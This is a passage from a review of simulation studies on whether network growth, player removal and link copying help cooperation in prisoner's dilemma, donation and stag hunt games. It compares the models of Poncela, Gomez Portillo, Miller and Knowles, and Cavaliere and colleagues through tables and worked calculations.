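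In one version of the group game, players paid a separate cost for every group they belonged to. When the multiplier was more than about 80 per cent of the average group size, some runs reached high levels of cooperation and others almost complete defection. Miller and Knowles could not establish the cause, but they suspect that the outcome depends on where the first cooperators happen to attach. Cooperators who join the core are converted to defection, while those who attach elsewhere may form a small group that survives. Paying for every group also favours players who belong to few groups.

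## Does the help come from the growing itself or from the network it leaves behind?

In a growing population, unlike a static one, the growth rule shapes the network, the order of arrival influences who becomes a hub, and newcomers keep bringing in fresh strategies. To find out which of these helps cooperators, researchers grew a network, stopped adding players and let the existing ones keep playing and copying one another. In some tests, they rearranged the links or the strategies before play continued. The two best-known models of payoff-based attachment gave opposite results.

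### The 2008 model after growth stops

We might expect cooperation to rise when growth stops, because defecting hubs would no longer get payoffs from new cooperators. In the 2008 model, half the newcomers cooperate, and a defecting hub gets T from each of these cooperators until they copy it.

Poncela and colleagues grew networks to 1,000 players and then continued the weak prisoner's dilemma without adding players. Below a temptation of about 2.5, the share of cooperators rose, usually by a large amount. The researchers attribute the rise to the hubs, which cooperators gradually take over, as they do on static scale-free networks. Above 2.5, cooperators died out because too few remained to take over the hubs.

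Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues repeated the test at ε = 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 0.99 in a book chapter, *Growing networks driven by the Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game*. When newcomers cared more about payoffs (higher ε), the network they left behind had more unequal degrees, and cooperators on it died out only at a higher temptation.

The level of cooperation when growth stops is an early measurement. With ten newcomers per round, the network reaches 1,000 players after about 100 rounds of copying, and half the players have taken part in fewer than 50 of those rounds.

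### Scrambling the links and reshuffling the strategies

The chapter also reports tests in which Poncela and colleagues grew networks to a final size of 4,000 players at ε = 0.99, made one of the changes in the table, and measured cooperation ten million rounds later.

| Change after growth | What stays the same | Cooperation in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Rewire the links at random | Every player's degree | Much lower |
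| Reassign the strategies at random | The network and the total share of cooperators | High, and higher than with no change |

Rewiring keeps the hubs but changes their neighbours. After rewiring, cooperation fell below the level on ordinary scale-free networks, so the unequal degrees cannot explain the high cooperation on the original network.

Reassigning the strategies probably helps because, when the temptation to defect is high, many hubs are defecting by the time growth stops. If 60 per cent of the population cooperates, a random reassignment gives each defecting hub a 60 per cent chance of becoming a cooperator.

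In a third test, Poncela and colleagues grew networks of 1,000 players at a temptation of T = 2.1, randomly reset half the players to cooperate and half to defect, and kept the networks fixed. They compared these with two kinds of static network of the same average degree, an ordinary scale-free network and a random one. The grown networks supported more cooperation than either at every temptation they tried between 1 and 3.

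They attribute its advantage to its many triangles and to the tendency of its hubs to link to players with few links instead of to one another. The scrambling test removes both features at once, so it does not show which one matters. Other evidence on triangles is mixed. Nath and colleagues compared scale-free networks with identical degrees and found that cooperation hardly depended on clustering. Kleineberg (2017), in *Metric clusters in evolutionary games on scale-free networks*, found that more clustering helped cooperators who started on the hubs.

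In the 2008 model, the finished network supports cooperation without newcomers. But the network is unusual because its hubs could form only while some players cooperated.

### The 2009 model gives the opposite result

Poncela and colleagues ran similar tests on their 2009 model, in which players play the donation game and copy by the Fermi rule. They grew at least 100 networks of 1,000 players for each setting, with α = 0.1 and a selection intensity β of 0.01, 0.1 or 0.5. They recorded cooperation when growth stopped and again 10,000 rounds later. Then they gave each player in the same finished networks a random strategy and ran the game for another 10,000 rounds.

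Cooperation fell after the network stopped growing, and there was almost none on networks restarted with random strategies. The selection intensity made little difference. Poncela and colleagues conclude that cooperators, not defectors, benefit from the steady arrival of new players, and that the network alone does not support much cooperation.

Newcomers could help cooperators in a way that has little to do with the shape of the network. Under the Fermi rule, a player always has some chance of copying a neighbour who earns less, so in a population of fixed size one strategy eventually dies out. A newcomer can bring the lost strategy back, but only while the population is still growing. An average of 30 per cent cooperators long after growth stops may therefore mean that everyone cooperates in 30 per cent of the runs and nobody does in the rest.

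Elapsed time is another possible explanation. Growth lasts about 100 rounds in these simulations, and the second measurement comes 10,000 rounds later. If cooperation declines slowly whether or not newcomers arrive, it would be high at the end of growth and low afterwards. Growing a network for 10,000 rounds would separate the two explanations, but at ten newcomers per round the network would reach 100,000 players.

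A static network could also receive new strategies if ten random players per round switched to a random strategy. This would supply new cooperators at the same rate as the newcomers do, without adding links. Poncela and colleagues did not include such a test, so their results do not separate the effect of new strategies from the effect of new links.

### Why the two models disagree

The models differ in several ways at once, and neither paper changes one feature while holding the others fixed.

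| | 2008 model | 2009 model |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Proportional imitation | Fermi rule |
| Weight of payoffs in attachment | Linear | Exponential |
| Game | Weak prisoner's dilemma | Donation game |
| Setting used for the restart with random strategies | ε = 0.99 | α = 0.1 |
| Cooperation after growth stops | Rises up to T ≈ 2.5 | Falls at α = 0.1 |

Poncela and colleagues blame the copying rule, since only the Fermi rule lets players copy a neighbour who earns less. This is most common among players with few links, whose payoffs differ little. If two of them earn 2 and 4, the one earning 4 copies the other with probability 0.27 at β = 0.5, 0.45 at β = 0.1 and 0.495 at β = 0.01. A hub that earns 100 more than its neighbour copies that neighbour with probability 0.27 at β = 0.01 and almost never at β = 0.5.

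Mistakes may contribute, but Gomez Portillo's results show that they do not always make cooperation fade. In *Building Cooperative Networks*, he stopped growth at 10,000 players and ran the game for at least 10,000 more rounds before measuring cooperation. Cooperation stayed high at ratios above the critical one. He used proportional imitation for the main results and reports equivalent results under the Fermi rule for any selection intensity above zero. However, his populations began with thousands of cooperators, which gave them far more protection against mistakes than a population grown from three founders would have.

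The choice of game could matter at least as much. A cooperating hub with 100 links, 30 of them to cooperators, earns 30 in the weak game. In the donation game at b = 3 and c = 1, it earns 90 − 100 = −10, less than the 0 earned by a defector with no cooperating neighbours. A cooperator's payoff in the donation game is negative when the share of cooperators among its neighbours is below 1/r, where r = b/c. After a random restart, about half of a hub's neighbours cooperate, but defectors usually spread at first. At r = 3, a cooperating hub loses its advantage when the share of cooperators among its neighbours falls below a third.

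Two studies of static networks support this explanation. Both used the Fermi rule and started half the players as cooperators at random positions. *Influence of initial distributions on robust cooperation in evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that cooperators dominated the weak game at most temptations between 1 and 2. Kleineberg used payoffs equivalent to a donation game at r = 3, and cooperation ended very low. The comparison is only suggestive because the networks differed. But Gomez Portillo, who used proportional imitation, also found that static scale-free networks need a high benefit-to-cost ratio in the donation game when cooperators start at random positions. We would therefore expect the 2009 restart to fail in the donation game even if nobody copied a poorer neighbour.

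*Coordination and growth* (Starnini, Sánchez and colleagues, 2011) gives more direct evidence that the form of the payoffs can change the result. The study kept the growth and copying rules of the 2008 model but used a stag hunt. Two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn nothing. When the strategies differ, the defector earns s and the cooperator loses s, where s lies between 0 and 1. The study then added 1 to every payoff. This leaves the differences between payoffs in a single game unchanged, so it has no effect in a population where everyone has the same number of links.

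With the original payoffs, hubs cooperated whenever cooperators and defectors coexisted. After growth stopped, the population moved towards full cooperation when s was small and towards full defection when s was large. With the extra 1, cooperators and defectors coexisted over a wide range of s, and both kinds of player became hubs.

The extra 1 per game matters because payoffs accumulate. Suppose s = 0.3 and a hub has 100 links, half of them to cooperators. Without the extra 1, the hub earns 50 − 15 = 35 if it cooperates and 15 if it defects, so it is 2.3 times as attractive to newcomers when it cooperates. With the extra 1, it earns 135 or 115, and the ratio falls to 1.17. A defecting hub then also earns 100 even if all its neighbours defect.

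The attachment formula may also explain part of the disagreement. When α is large, the outcome depends on the players around two or three hubs. Ordinary static networks are less sensitive. In *Robustness of Cooperation in the Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma on Complex Networks*, Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues found that which players became permanent cooperators depended little on how many cooperators there were at the start.

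In the 2009 tests, Poncela and colleagues report the restart only for α = 0.1, so the conclusion that the finished network does not help cooperators rests on that one value. Payoffs attract newcomers much less strongly there than at α = 1, and the 2008 model also supported less cooperation after growth when payoffs mattered less. At α = 1 and high benefit-to-cost ratios, cooperators still made up nearly the whole population 10,000 rounds after growth, so any decline there did not remove them.

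### Defecting hubs that outlast growth

The 2008 paper attributed the rise in cooperation to hubs that become cooperators, but in later simulations some hubs kept defecting. In *Cooperative scale-free networks despite the presence of defector hubs*, Poncela and colleagues followed networks grown at T = 2.2 and ε = 0.99. Most players with few links were cooperating within 10,000 rounds after growth stopped, but some hubs still defected after ten million rounds. At low temptations, almost no runs ended with a defecting hub, but the share that did increased rapidly with T.

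A lone defecting hub on a static network should not last, because its payoff falls as its neighbours copy it. Some process must therefore keep supplying the surviving defecting hubs with cooperators after the network stops growing.

Floría, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2008), in *Social Network Reciprocity as a Phase Transition in Evolutionary Cooperation*, showed how a second hub can do this. In their "dipole model", a defecting hub and a cooperating hub are not linked to each other but share many neighbours. The cooperating hub also has neighbours of its own, all cooperators, who have no links to the shared ones. Players use proportional imitation.

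The proof compares payoffs in the weak game. A shared neighbour who cooperates earns 1 from the cooperating hub and 1 from each cooperator it is linked to within the shared set. The defecting hub is linked to that neighbour and to all the same cooperators, and earns T from each, so it always earns more and none of its neighbours can convert it.

The cooperating hub is safe if it has enough private neighbours. A shared neighbour who defects earns T from the cooperating hub and T from each of its cooperating neighbours in the shared set, so it earns at most T(q + 1), where q is the largest number of links any shared neighbour has to other shared neighbours. The cooperating hub earns at least 1 from each private neighbour. It therefore never switches if the number of private neighbours is greater than

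T(q + 1).

At T = 1.5, the hub needs two private neighbours if the shared neighbours have no links to one another, and seven if each has up to three such links. Both hubs then keep their strategies for ever, while the shared neighbours keep switching between the two strategies.

Suppose the hubs share 100 neighbours who are not linked to one another, the cooperating hub has another 100 neighbours of its own, and T = 1.5. The shared neighbours settle at about half cooperators, and each switches about once every four rounds. The cooperating hub earns 150 and the defecting hub 75, but the defecting hub cannot copy the cooperating hub because the two are not linked. Each shared neighbour that switches back to cooperating adds 1.5 to the defecting hub's payoff. This is a larger version of the arrangement Li and colleagues described, in which one player sits between two hubs.

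In the donation game, the cooperating hub needs many more private neighbours to be safe, because it pays a cost for every shared neighbour. At r = 3, when all 100 shared neighbours defect, it needs 52 private neighbours instead of two.

The grown networks resemble this arrangement. Their defecting hubs depend on poorly linked cooperators, and the well-linked cooperators around a cooperating hub correspond to the private neighbours. The proof applies only to the dipole, so it explains how a defecting hub can survive for ten million rounds but does not show that a particular hub in a grown network will.

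Poncela and colleagues suggest that the change was also slow because cooperators and defectors of the same degree earned nearly equal payoffs in the run they examined. Equal payoffs would slow copying between two linked hubs, but unlinked hubs never compare payoffs, so the lack of a link explains more.

Defecting hubs should be less durable under the Fermi rule. In the example above, a hub that earns 75 would copy a neighbour who earns 1 with probability 0.0006 at β = 0.1. Half its neighbours cooperate, so it would switch to cooperation after about 3,300 rounds on average. At β = 1 it would in practice never switch.

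Poncela and colleagues compare these hubs to the people at the top of a pyramid scheme. In their model, most of the exploitation ends when new players stop joining, but some of these hubs can still exploit the players they share with cooperating hubs.

### Growing and static networks in Gomez Portillo's simulations

Gomez Portillo compared populations that had grown with populations that started at full size, rather than stopping a growing network. Under preferential attachment, the critical ratio for growing populations was about 2.9, however many links each newcomer made. For static populations it was much higher and rose with the number of links. He notes that an earlier study of static networks reported the opposite effect of adding links, and asks for further checks.

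His two sets of simulations differ in more than growth.

| | Growing populations | Static populations |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | All the founders | Half the players |
| Position of the first defectors | At the edge, with few links | Anywhere, including the hubs |
| Arrival of defectors | A few between rounds of copying | All present from the first round |

Gomez Portillo attributes the gap to the first two differences, treats both as consequences of growth, and concludes that growth is essential. But a static network can also start with many cooperators on its hubs. If cooperation then survived at a ratio close to 2.9, growth would matter mainly because it leads to that starting arrangement.

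He suggests viewing the usual static test, in which a random half of the players defect, as a cooperative population in which half the members, hubs included, have suddenly switched to defection. That is a far more severe shock than the arrival of a few newcomers at the edge of the network.

The missing control would be a static scale-free network in which the oldest half cooperate and the newest half defect, with players using the donation game and proportional imitation. A rough calculation suggests that it would not need a much higher ratio than growth does. Under preferential attachment, a player's number of links grows as the square root of the population. When 5,000 defectors join 5,000 cooperators before anyone copies, each founder gains about 41 per cent more links. The average founder has 2m cooperating neighbours and gains 0.83m defecting ones, while the average newcomer has 0.83m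 links to founders. The founder earns more if

2m(b − c) − 0.83mc > 0.83mb, which simplifies to r > 2.41.

The same comparison gives r > 2 for newcomers who arrive one at a time. As before, using averages makes both figures too low, so the difference between them is more informative than their values.

Nobody appears to have run this exact control, but *Influence of initial distributions* comes closest. It uses static scale-free networks of 3,000 players with an average degree of 4, accumulated payoffs and the Fermi rule. When the players with the fewest links defected at the start, leaving cooperators in the hubs, cooperation was high at almost every level of temptation, even if only a small share of the players cooperated at first. When defectors held the hubs and made up more than half the population, cooperators died out at every level of temptation.

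Starting positions can thus produce robust cooperation without any growth. But the study used the weak game, in which a cooperating hub loses nothing to its defecting neighbours, so its results do not establish how far the critical ratio would fall in Gomez Portillo's donation game.

Kleineberg's simulations do include that cost. He used networks of 20,000 players with an average degree of about 6, and half the players started as cooperators in every run. At payoffs equivalent to r = 3, cooperators who started at random positions nearly disappeared. When he chose the first cooperators with probability proportional to their degree, cooperation became very common, but only if the degrees were unequal enough. On less unequal networks, which were still scale-free, choosing them this way no longer sustained cooperation, and defection prevailed.

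He also tried placing the first cooperators in one compact group of similar players, who link mostly to one another. These groups outperformed the hubs on a strongly clustered network with an exponent of 2.9, but the hubs did better at 2.4, where degrees are more unequal. A group that was merely connected did no better than cooperators placed at random. The small share of links leading out of the compact groups protected them.

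Gomez Portillo also gives an exponent of 2.9 for ordinary preferential attachment. Hub positions alone may therefore be too weak an advantage on his networks when half the players defect. His populations also started with cooperators in every position, and newcomers were never more than a small fraction of the population between rounds of copying. Kleineberg's networks have many more triangles than ordinary preferential attachment produces, so this comparison is not the missing control either.

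In Gomez Portillo's simulations with mutants, cooperation lasted at a ratio of only 2 without any newcomers, on networks where everyone began as a cooperator. His new copying rule protected the hubs, but the result suggests that a cooperative start matters more than continued growth.

### Slow growth and fast growth

If growth helps cooperation, its pace should matter. The models disagree on this as well.

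| Model | Newcomers' first strategy | Effect of faster growth |
|---|---|---|
| Gomez Portillo | All defect | Little effect up to 1 per cent growth per round, then harmful |
| Poncela and colleagues, 2008 | Half cooperate | Little effect between 1 and 20 newcomers per round |
| Poncela and colleagues, 2009 | Half cooperate | More cooperation when growth stops |
| Starnini and colleagues, stag hunt | Half cooperate | More cooperation, up to 10 or 20 newcomers per round |

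Gomez Portillo's result follows from a race between arrivals and conversions. Suppose the population grows by a fraction n between rounds, every newcomer defects, and each defector switches to cooperation with probability p per round. If no cooperator ever switches, the share of defectors settles at

n / (n + p).

With p = 0.1, the calculated share of defectors is 1 per cent at n = 0.001, 9 per cent at n = 0.01 and 50 per cent at n = 0.1. The real share is higher because the calculation leaves out the cooperators whom defectors convert, and these become more numerous as defectors accumulate. Gomez Portillo found that the critical ratio starts to rise at some growth rate above 0.01, and that beyond a certain rate no ratio is high enough.

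He expects populations whose growth slows as they approach a maximum size to do at least as well. In such a population n falls over time, so existing defectors have more rounds to switch before the next ones arrive.

When some newcomers cooperate, each new link can be worth having. If a newcomer cooperates with probability P_c, its link changes a cooperating founder's payoff by P_c·b − c on average. This is positive if

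r > 1/P_c.

For P_c = 1/2, faster growth helps the founders when r is above 2. For P_c = 0, founders lose c on every link, so newcomers lower their payoff whatever the value of r. Slow growth can thus help Gomez Portillo's populations, while fast growth helps those of the 2009 model. Payoff-based attachment strengthens the benefit of fast growth because newcomers link mostly to the founders while the founders earn the most.

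Starnini and colleagues describe how this advantage builds up when many newcomers arrive before the next round of copying. A player who earned slightly more than the others gains many links at once, which raises its payoff further and helps it attract the next group too. With fewer than one newcomer per round, this never happens in their stag hunt, and the population stays close to the strategy that wins among the founders.

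Part of the effect in the 2009 model may come from when Poncela and colleagues measured cooperation. They measured it when the network reached 1,000 players, which takes about 100 rounds with ten newcomers per round but about 10,000 rounds with one newcomer every ten rounds. Slowly growing populations therefore had more time to lose their cooperators, and at α = 0.1 cooperation did fall over 10,000 rounds without newcomers. Above a certain number of rounds per newcomer, however, cooperation no longer depended on the pace of growth. Poncela and colleagues take this to mean that the players have settled before the next newcomer arrives.

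Li, Jin and Song (2012), in *Evolutionary game on a stochastic growth network*, varied how fast the network grew relative to how fast players copied one another in a prisoner's dilemma. Faster growth raised the average payoffs of both cooperators and defectors, and the relative speed also significantly affected how many players cooperated.

The condition r > 1/P_c suggests that researchers could connect these results by varying the share of newcomers who cooperate in a single model while keeping everything else fixed. At r = 3, faster growth should help the founders when more than a third of the newcomers cooperate and harm them when fewer do.

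## What happens when players can also leave?

In the 2008 model of payoff-based attachment, players join but never leave, so if a poor structure arises by chance as the network grows, it is permanent. In several later models, players can also leave. In some of these, cooperation takes over even when the founders defect, and then persists. In others, it collapses and recovers repeatedly.

### Removing the lowest earners

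In their 2015 study, Miller and Knowles added a removal step to the 2008 model. Newcomers join as before, half of them cooperating, with ε = 0.99. When the population reaches 1,000, the model removes the players with the lowest payoffs and their links, then any players left with no links. The population grows back to 1,000 at ten newcomers per round, and the removal repeats.

The simulations removed between 2.5 and 50 per cent of the players each time, and the results for each setting are averages of 25 runs of 2,000 rounds. Removing less than 20 per cent produced more cooperation than growth alone when the temptation T was above about 1.6. Removing 2.5 or 5 per cent worked best, and the benefit vanished only when the share removed was as small as 0.1 per cent, or one player at a time.

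The percentage of players removed at a time has little effect on how many leave in the long run. At 2.5 per cent, 25 players leave about every three rounds, and at 50 per cent, 500 leave every 50 rounds, so about ten leave per round either way. But a small removal takes only the very lowest earners, who tend to have few links, while a large one also takes some of the well-linked players that cooperators depend on.

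When the temptation to defect was below about 1.6, growth alone led to more cooperation than growth with removal, because cooperators could take over the whole network once newcomers stopped arriving. With removal, about five new defectors arrive every round. If each takes ten rounds on average to switch to cooperation, about 50 players, or 5 per cent of the population, are defecting at any time.

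### Starting from defectors

Removal made the most difference when the founders defected. At T = 2.2, defectors took over all ten runs without removal, but all ten runs became cooperative when 2.5 per cent of the players left each time.

At the same temptation, growth alone gives mixed outcomes when the founders cooperate. When players could also be removed, cooperation jumped from a low to a high level in most runs, and that level was at least as high as in the best run without removal. In one batch of ten runs founded by cooperators, one run never made this jump, and its network had fewer well-linked players than the others.

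At temptation values where cooperation could arise, more than 95 per cent of the runs founded by cooperators made the jump within 2,000 rounds. Runs founded by defectors took up to 20,000 rounds to reach the same success rate.

The founders' strategy therefore mattered much less in the end. Without removal, cooperating founders had a clear advantage. With 5 per cent removal, they led to more cooperation in only 129 of 240 pairs of runs. Miller and Knowles conclude that the founders have little or no effect when more than 2.5 per cent of players leave each time. But cooperating founders led to more cooperation in over half the pairs at all seven percentages, so a small advantage probably remains. This may be because some runs founded by defectors had not yet made the jump to cooperation after 2,000 rounds.

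Removal also worked on existing networks. Miller and Knowles took random networks of 1,000 players with an average of four links and filled them with cooperators, defectors or an equal mixture. They then applied 2.5 per cent removal and regrowth for 20,000 rounds. All three starting populations ended with almost the same level of cooperation at every level of temptation to defect. Even networks that began with only defectors developed hubs, and their degree distributions came to approximately follow a power law.

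### Why removal helps

Without removal, the defectors who earn nothing in the core of a network founded by defectors stay there permanently. Removal takes them out of the network, and their replacements choose new neighbours instead of inheriting the old links, so the structure of the network can change again. In the 2015 model, the oldest players leave first when several have the same low payoff, which makes it easier to remove defecting founders.

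A defector can avoid removal by exploiting a cooperator, but usually not for long. Suppose T = 2.2 and a cooperating newcomer links to two defectors. Each defector earns 2.2 and the newcomer earns 0. Once the newcomer copies one of them, all three earn nothing from one another and are at risk again. Two cooperators who link to each other earn 1 each while both cooperate, so they are not removed as long as enough other players earn nothing.

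Such a pair is still fragile. Suppose each of the two cooperators also has one defecting neighbour, and everyone else earns nothing. At ε = 0.99, the pair receives about 12 per cent of the next links and the two defectors about 27 per cent. Most pairs will probably disappear, but five new cooperators arrive every round, so a larger cluster has thousands of chances to form. This would explain why the jump to cooperation comes at an unpredictable time and then happens quickly.

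The argument depends partly on the game. In the donation game, a cooperating newcomer with two defecting neighbours earns −2c, while a defector among defectors earns 0. Removing the lowest earners would therefore remove the first cooperators before the defectors they need to replace. The 2015 simulations cannot show how much this matters. It does not always prevent cooperation, since Miller and Knowles also obtained cooperation from defecting founders in their public goods games, where contributing has a real cost.

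Miller and Knowles also removed players at random to test whether it matters who leaves. Cooperation was lower than when the lowest earners left, and the percentage removed no longer made a difference. We would expect this if about ten players leave per round at every percentage and payoffs do not affect who leaves.

Random removal led to less cooperation than growth alone when the founders cooperated, and to more when they defected. Random losses break up bad structures as well as good ones, and newcomers who prefer high earners can then build something better. *Cooperation on Social Networks and Its Robustness* (2012) reports a related decline in cooperation on networks that do not grow. Players there cut their links and formed the same number elsewhere, regardless of earnings, and cooperation declined steadily as they did so more often.

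### Newcomers who choose at random

Under payoff-based attachment, whom a newcomer links to depends on the payoffs of everyone in the network, which Miller and Knowles consider unrealistic for simple organisms. In their 2016 minimal model, newcomers therefore link to two existing players at random, without needing information about anyone. Only the removal step favours players with higher payoffs, although players still compare payoffs with a neighbour when they copy.

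The removal step is also less exact than ranking everyone. It draws ten players at random out of 1,000, puts the lowest earner on a list, and repeats this until the list holds 2.5 per cent of the population. A player in the top half can be listed only if all ten players drawn are from the top half, which happens in about one draw in a thousand. About two thirds of the draws include someone from the lowest tenth.

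Miller and Knowles compared four versions of the model, with ten runs of 2,000 rounds for each setting.

| Newcomers link to | Does anyone leave? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| High earners | No | Depends strongly on the founders |
| Random players | No | Less cooperation than with high earners when the founders cooperate |
| Random players | Yes | At least as much cooperation as linking to high earners without removal |
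| High earners | Yes | The most cooperation |

Removing players did not widen the limited range of degrees that random attachment produces, so cooperation in the weak game does not require a scale-free network. Miller and Knowles suggest that grouping among cooperators may matter more than very unequal degrees.

The comparison leaves open whether unequal degrees are necessary, because older players still have more links than newer ones under random attachment. With removal, payoff-based attachment also did better than random attachment. Hubs seem to help, but removal can make up for their absence except at very high temptations, where defectors take over and almost everyone earns nothing, so removal is practically random.

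### Copying a player's strategy and its links

Cavaliere, Sedwards and colleagues (2011), in *Prosperity is associated with instability in dynamical networks*, studied a population of constant size in which one player joins and another leaves at each step.

1. The newcomer picks a role model from the whole population, with probability proportional to (1 + δ)^payoff. The larger δ is, the more payoffs matter.
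2. It copies the role model's strategy, but with a small probability u it takes the other strategy instead.
3. It links to the role model with probability p, and to each of the role model's neighbours with probability q.
4. A player chosen at random leaves, whatever it earned.

Existing players never change strategy, so cooperation spreads or declines only through newcomers. A newcomer can be thought of as a child that inherits its parent's behaviour and some of its social connections. Players play the donation game, and the main simulations had 100 players and a benefit-to-cost ratio of 3. Newcomers linked to their role model with probability p = 0.6 and copied each of its links with probability q = 0.85. The mutation rate u was 0.0001 and δ was 0.01. Each run lasted 100 million steps, enough to replace the whole population about a million times.

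The population spent most of its time cooperating, with occasional short periods in which everyone defected. The links changed along with the strategies, in a repeating cycle.

When most players cooperate, those with many links earn the most and become role models more often. Newcomers copy many of their links, so the network becomes dense. If newcomers copy 85 per cent of a role model's links (q = 0.85), role models need about a sixth more links than the average player to keep the average at 40.

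A denser network raises everyone's payoff, but it also helps a mutant who defects. A defector with k cooperating neighbours earns kc more than a cooperator in the same position. If b = 3 and c = 1, the defector is 1.04 times as likely as the cooperator to become a role model when k = 4, and 1.8 times as likely when k = 60.

Defectors also take longer to lose their advantage when they have more neighbours. A defector earns less than a cooperator surrounded by cooperators once more than k/r of its own k neighbours defect. When r = 3, that takes two defecting neighbours out of four, or 21 out of 60. By the time 21 neighbours have defected, defectors may already be spreading through the whole population.

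Defectors then take over quickly, while the network falls apart more slowly. Once everyone defects, all payoffs are zero and newcomers pick their role models at random, so well-linked players no longer have an advantage. The average number of links gradually falls to about p/(1 − q), which is 4 here. The network also breaks into separate pieces, which can never rejoin because a newcomer links only to its role model and the role model's neighbours, who all belong to one piece.

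Recovery begins when a mutant cooperates. It earns slightly less than anyone else, but at δ = 0.01 it is only a little less likely to become a role model. If a newcomer does pick it as a role model, the newcomer usually cooperates too, and the two may link and benefit each other. Recovery is slow at first, and most attempts probably fail. But if a small group of cooperators survives, it attracts more and more newcomers, and its piece of the network outgrows the others. Cooperation and the number of links then rise together.

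Cavaliere and colleagues compare this cycle with bacterial films. Cooperating cells of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* produce a sticky substance that holds the film together. Mutants that do not produce it then spread until the film falls apart, and the surviving cooperators may rebuild it.

### Prosperity against stability

The probability q of copying a neighbour's link had a much larger effect than p. The table's second column gives an estimate of the average number of links when everyone defects, p/(1 − q) with p = 0.6. The last column gives what Cavaliere and colleagues observed at b/c = 3.

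| Chance of copying each link (q) | Links per player when everyone defects | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 | Few links whether players cooperated or defected |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | Cooperators lived in separate groups, and reversals were rare |
| 0.75 | 2.4 | Cooperators formed dense networks, and reversals were about a hundred times as frequent as at q = 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 6 | Cooperators again formed much denser networks than defectors did |

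At q = 0.6, a defector can ruin its own group but does not easily spread to the others, so cooperation is stable. But the population is poor because its members have few partners. Cavaliere and colleagues measure prosperity as the total payoff divided by what the population would earn if everyone cooperated and linked to everyone else. A hundred cooperators with four links each reach only 4 per cent of that maximum.

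Prosperity was highest at a larger value of q, close to the value at which the population switched most often between cooperation and defection. As q approached 1, the network behaved like a population in which everyone meets everyone, and defectors dominated.

*Detecting the Collapse of Cooperation in Evolving Networks* (Cavaliere, Yang and colleagues, 2016) reports a later study without mutation. A single defector was introduced into a network of 100 cooperators, 20,000 times for each value of q. Over a wide range of q, the defector practically always disappeared, but beyond a threshold, defectors usually took over. This threshold was lower when payoffs mattered more. As q approached it, the defectors that disappeared took longer to do so, which could serve as a warning that cooperation was close to collapse.

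In the reverse experiment, a single cooperator among defectors became more likely to take over as q fell, but it never did so in every run. Defection was therefore harder to displace than cooperation, and the recovery of cooperation in the long simulations depends on repeated mutations.

### When cooperators are in the majority

Cavaliere and colleagues also calculated when cooperators make up more than half the population on average. Their result applies when payoffs have only a slight effect on who becomes a role model. Let G be the probability that two linked players use the same strategy. Let Ḡ be the probability that one of them uses the same strategy as a player drawn at random from the population. Cooperators are in the majority if

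b/c > (1 − Ḡ)/(G − Ḡ).

This has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with (G − Ḡ)/(1 − Ḡ) in place of relatedness. In this model, linked players really are relatives. Two players can be linked only if the link has survived every birth since their last common ancestor, and each birth breaks it with probability 1 − q. If we measure time in units of N²/2 steps, the chance that two players are still linked falls as e^(−ντ), where τ is the time since their common ancestor and

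ν = N(1 − q).

Players whose common ancestor is recent are therefore much more likely to be linked, and they usually share its strategy. For a large population with rare mutation, the condition becomes

b/c > (3 + 3ν + ν²)/(2ν + ν²).

The probability p does not appear because it reduces links between close relatives and links between distant relatives in the same proportion. For N = 100 and q = 0.85, ν is 15 and b/c has to exceed only 1.07. For a static network with as many links as the defectors have here, the rule b/c > k from Ohtsuki and colleagues would require a ratio above about 4. The thresholds differ partly because a cooperator's neighbours in the static model compete with it for the next empty place, while here everyone competes with everyone. In the simulations, cooperation exceeded 75 per cent over a wide range of p and q when b/c was only 1.1.

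### Tit-for-tat on the same kind of network

Zhang (2021), in *A game-theoretical dynamic imitation model on networks*, replaced the one-shot game with a repeated one in which two linked players meet w times. Some players always defect. Others play tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first meeting and then copying their partner's previous move. Two tit-for-tat players earn w(b − c) each. When a tit-for-tat player meets a defector, it loses c and the defector gains b in the first meeting, and then both defect.

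Zhang's model is otherwise nearly the same as that of Cavaliere and colleagues, except that a newcomer always links to its role model. The analysis again assumes a large population and a slight effect of payoffs. When mutation is rare, Zhang's formula simplifies to

b/c > wA/(wA − ν − 3), where A = ν² + 3ν + 3.

Setting w = 1 gives the condition for the one-shot game. The table uses ν = N(1 − q) with N = 100, so the values are approximate.

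| Chance of copying each link (q) | ν | One meeting | Two meetings | Ten meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 15 | 1.07 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 1.23 | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 2.33 | 1.40 | 1.06 |
| 1 | 0 | No ratio is enough | 2 | 1.11 |

Repetition matters most in dense networks, where cooperation in the one-shot game requires a high benefit-to-cost ratio or is not favored at any ratio. In sparse networks, linked players are already so closely related that a second meeting changes little.

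The last row equals 1 + 1/(w − 1), which is also the ratio at which a population of tit-for-tat players can resist a few defectors when everyone meets everyone. If mutation is frequent instead, the threshold rises towards 1 + 2/(w − 1) for every q. At that ratio, tit-for-tat and defection do equally well when half the population plays each strategy and everyone meets everyone. Zhang shows that the network's threshold is always below 1 + 2/(w − 1), so copying links helps cooperation.

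These formulas describe averages over a very long time, so they cannot rule out collapses. A population that cooperates 90 per cent of the time and defects for the rest still satisfies them. At b/c = 3 and N = 100, the one-shot formula predicts a cooperative majority up to q of about 0.99, but in the simulations cooperation already collapsed often at q = 0.75. Cavaliere and colleagues accept that the calculation does not fully describe what they observed.

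### Why cooperation lasts in one model and collapses in another

In several thousand simulations, Miller and Knowles never saw a cooperative population return to widespread defection. Cavaliere and colleagues, whose model differs from theirs in almost every respect, saw this happen repeatedly.

| | Miller and Knowles, 2015 | Cavaliere and colleagues, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Game | Weak prisoner's dilemma | Donation game |
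| Players | 1,000 | 100 |
| Who leaves | The lowest earners | Anyone |
| Newcomer's strategy | Random | The role model's, with rare exceptions |
| Newcomer's links | Two | As many as it copies from the role model |
| Existing players | Copy neighbours | Never change strategy |
| Longest runs | About 200 replacements of the population | About a million replacements |

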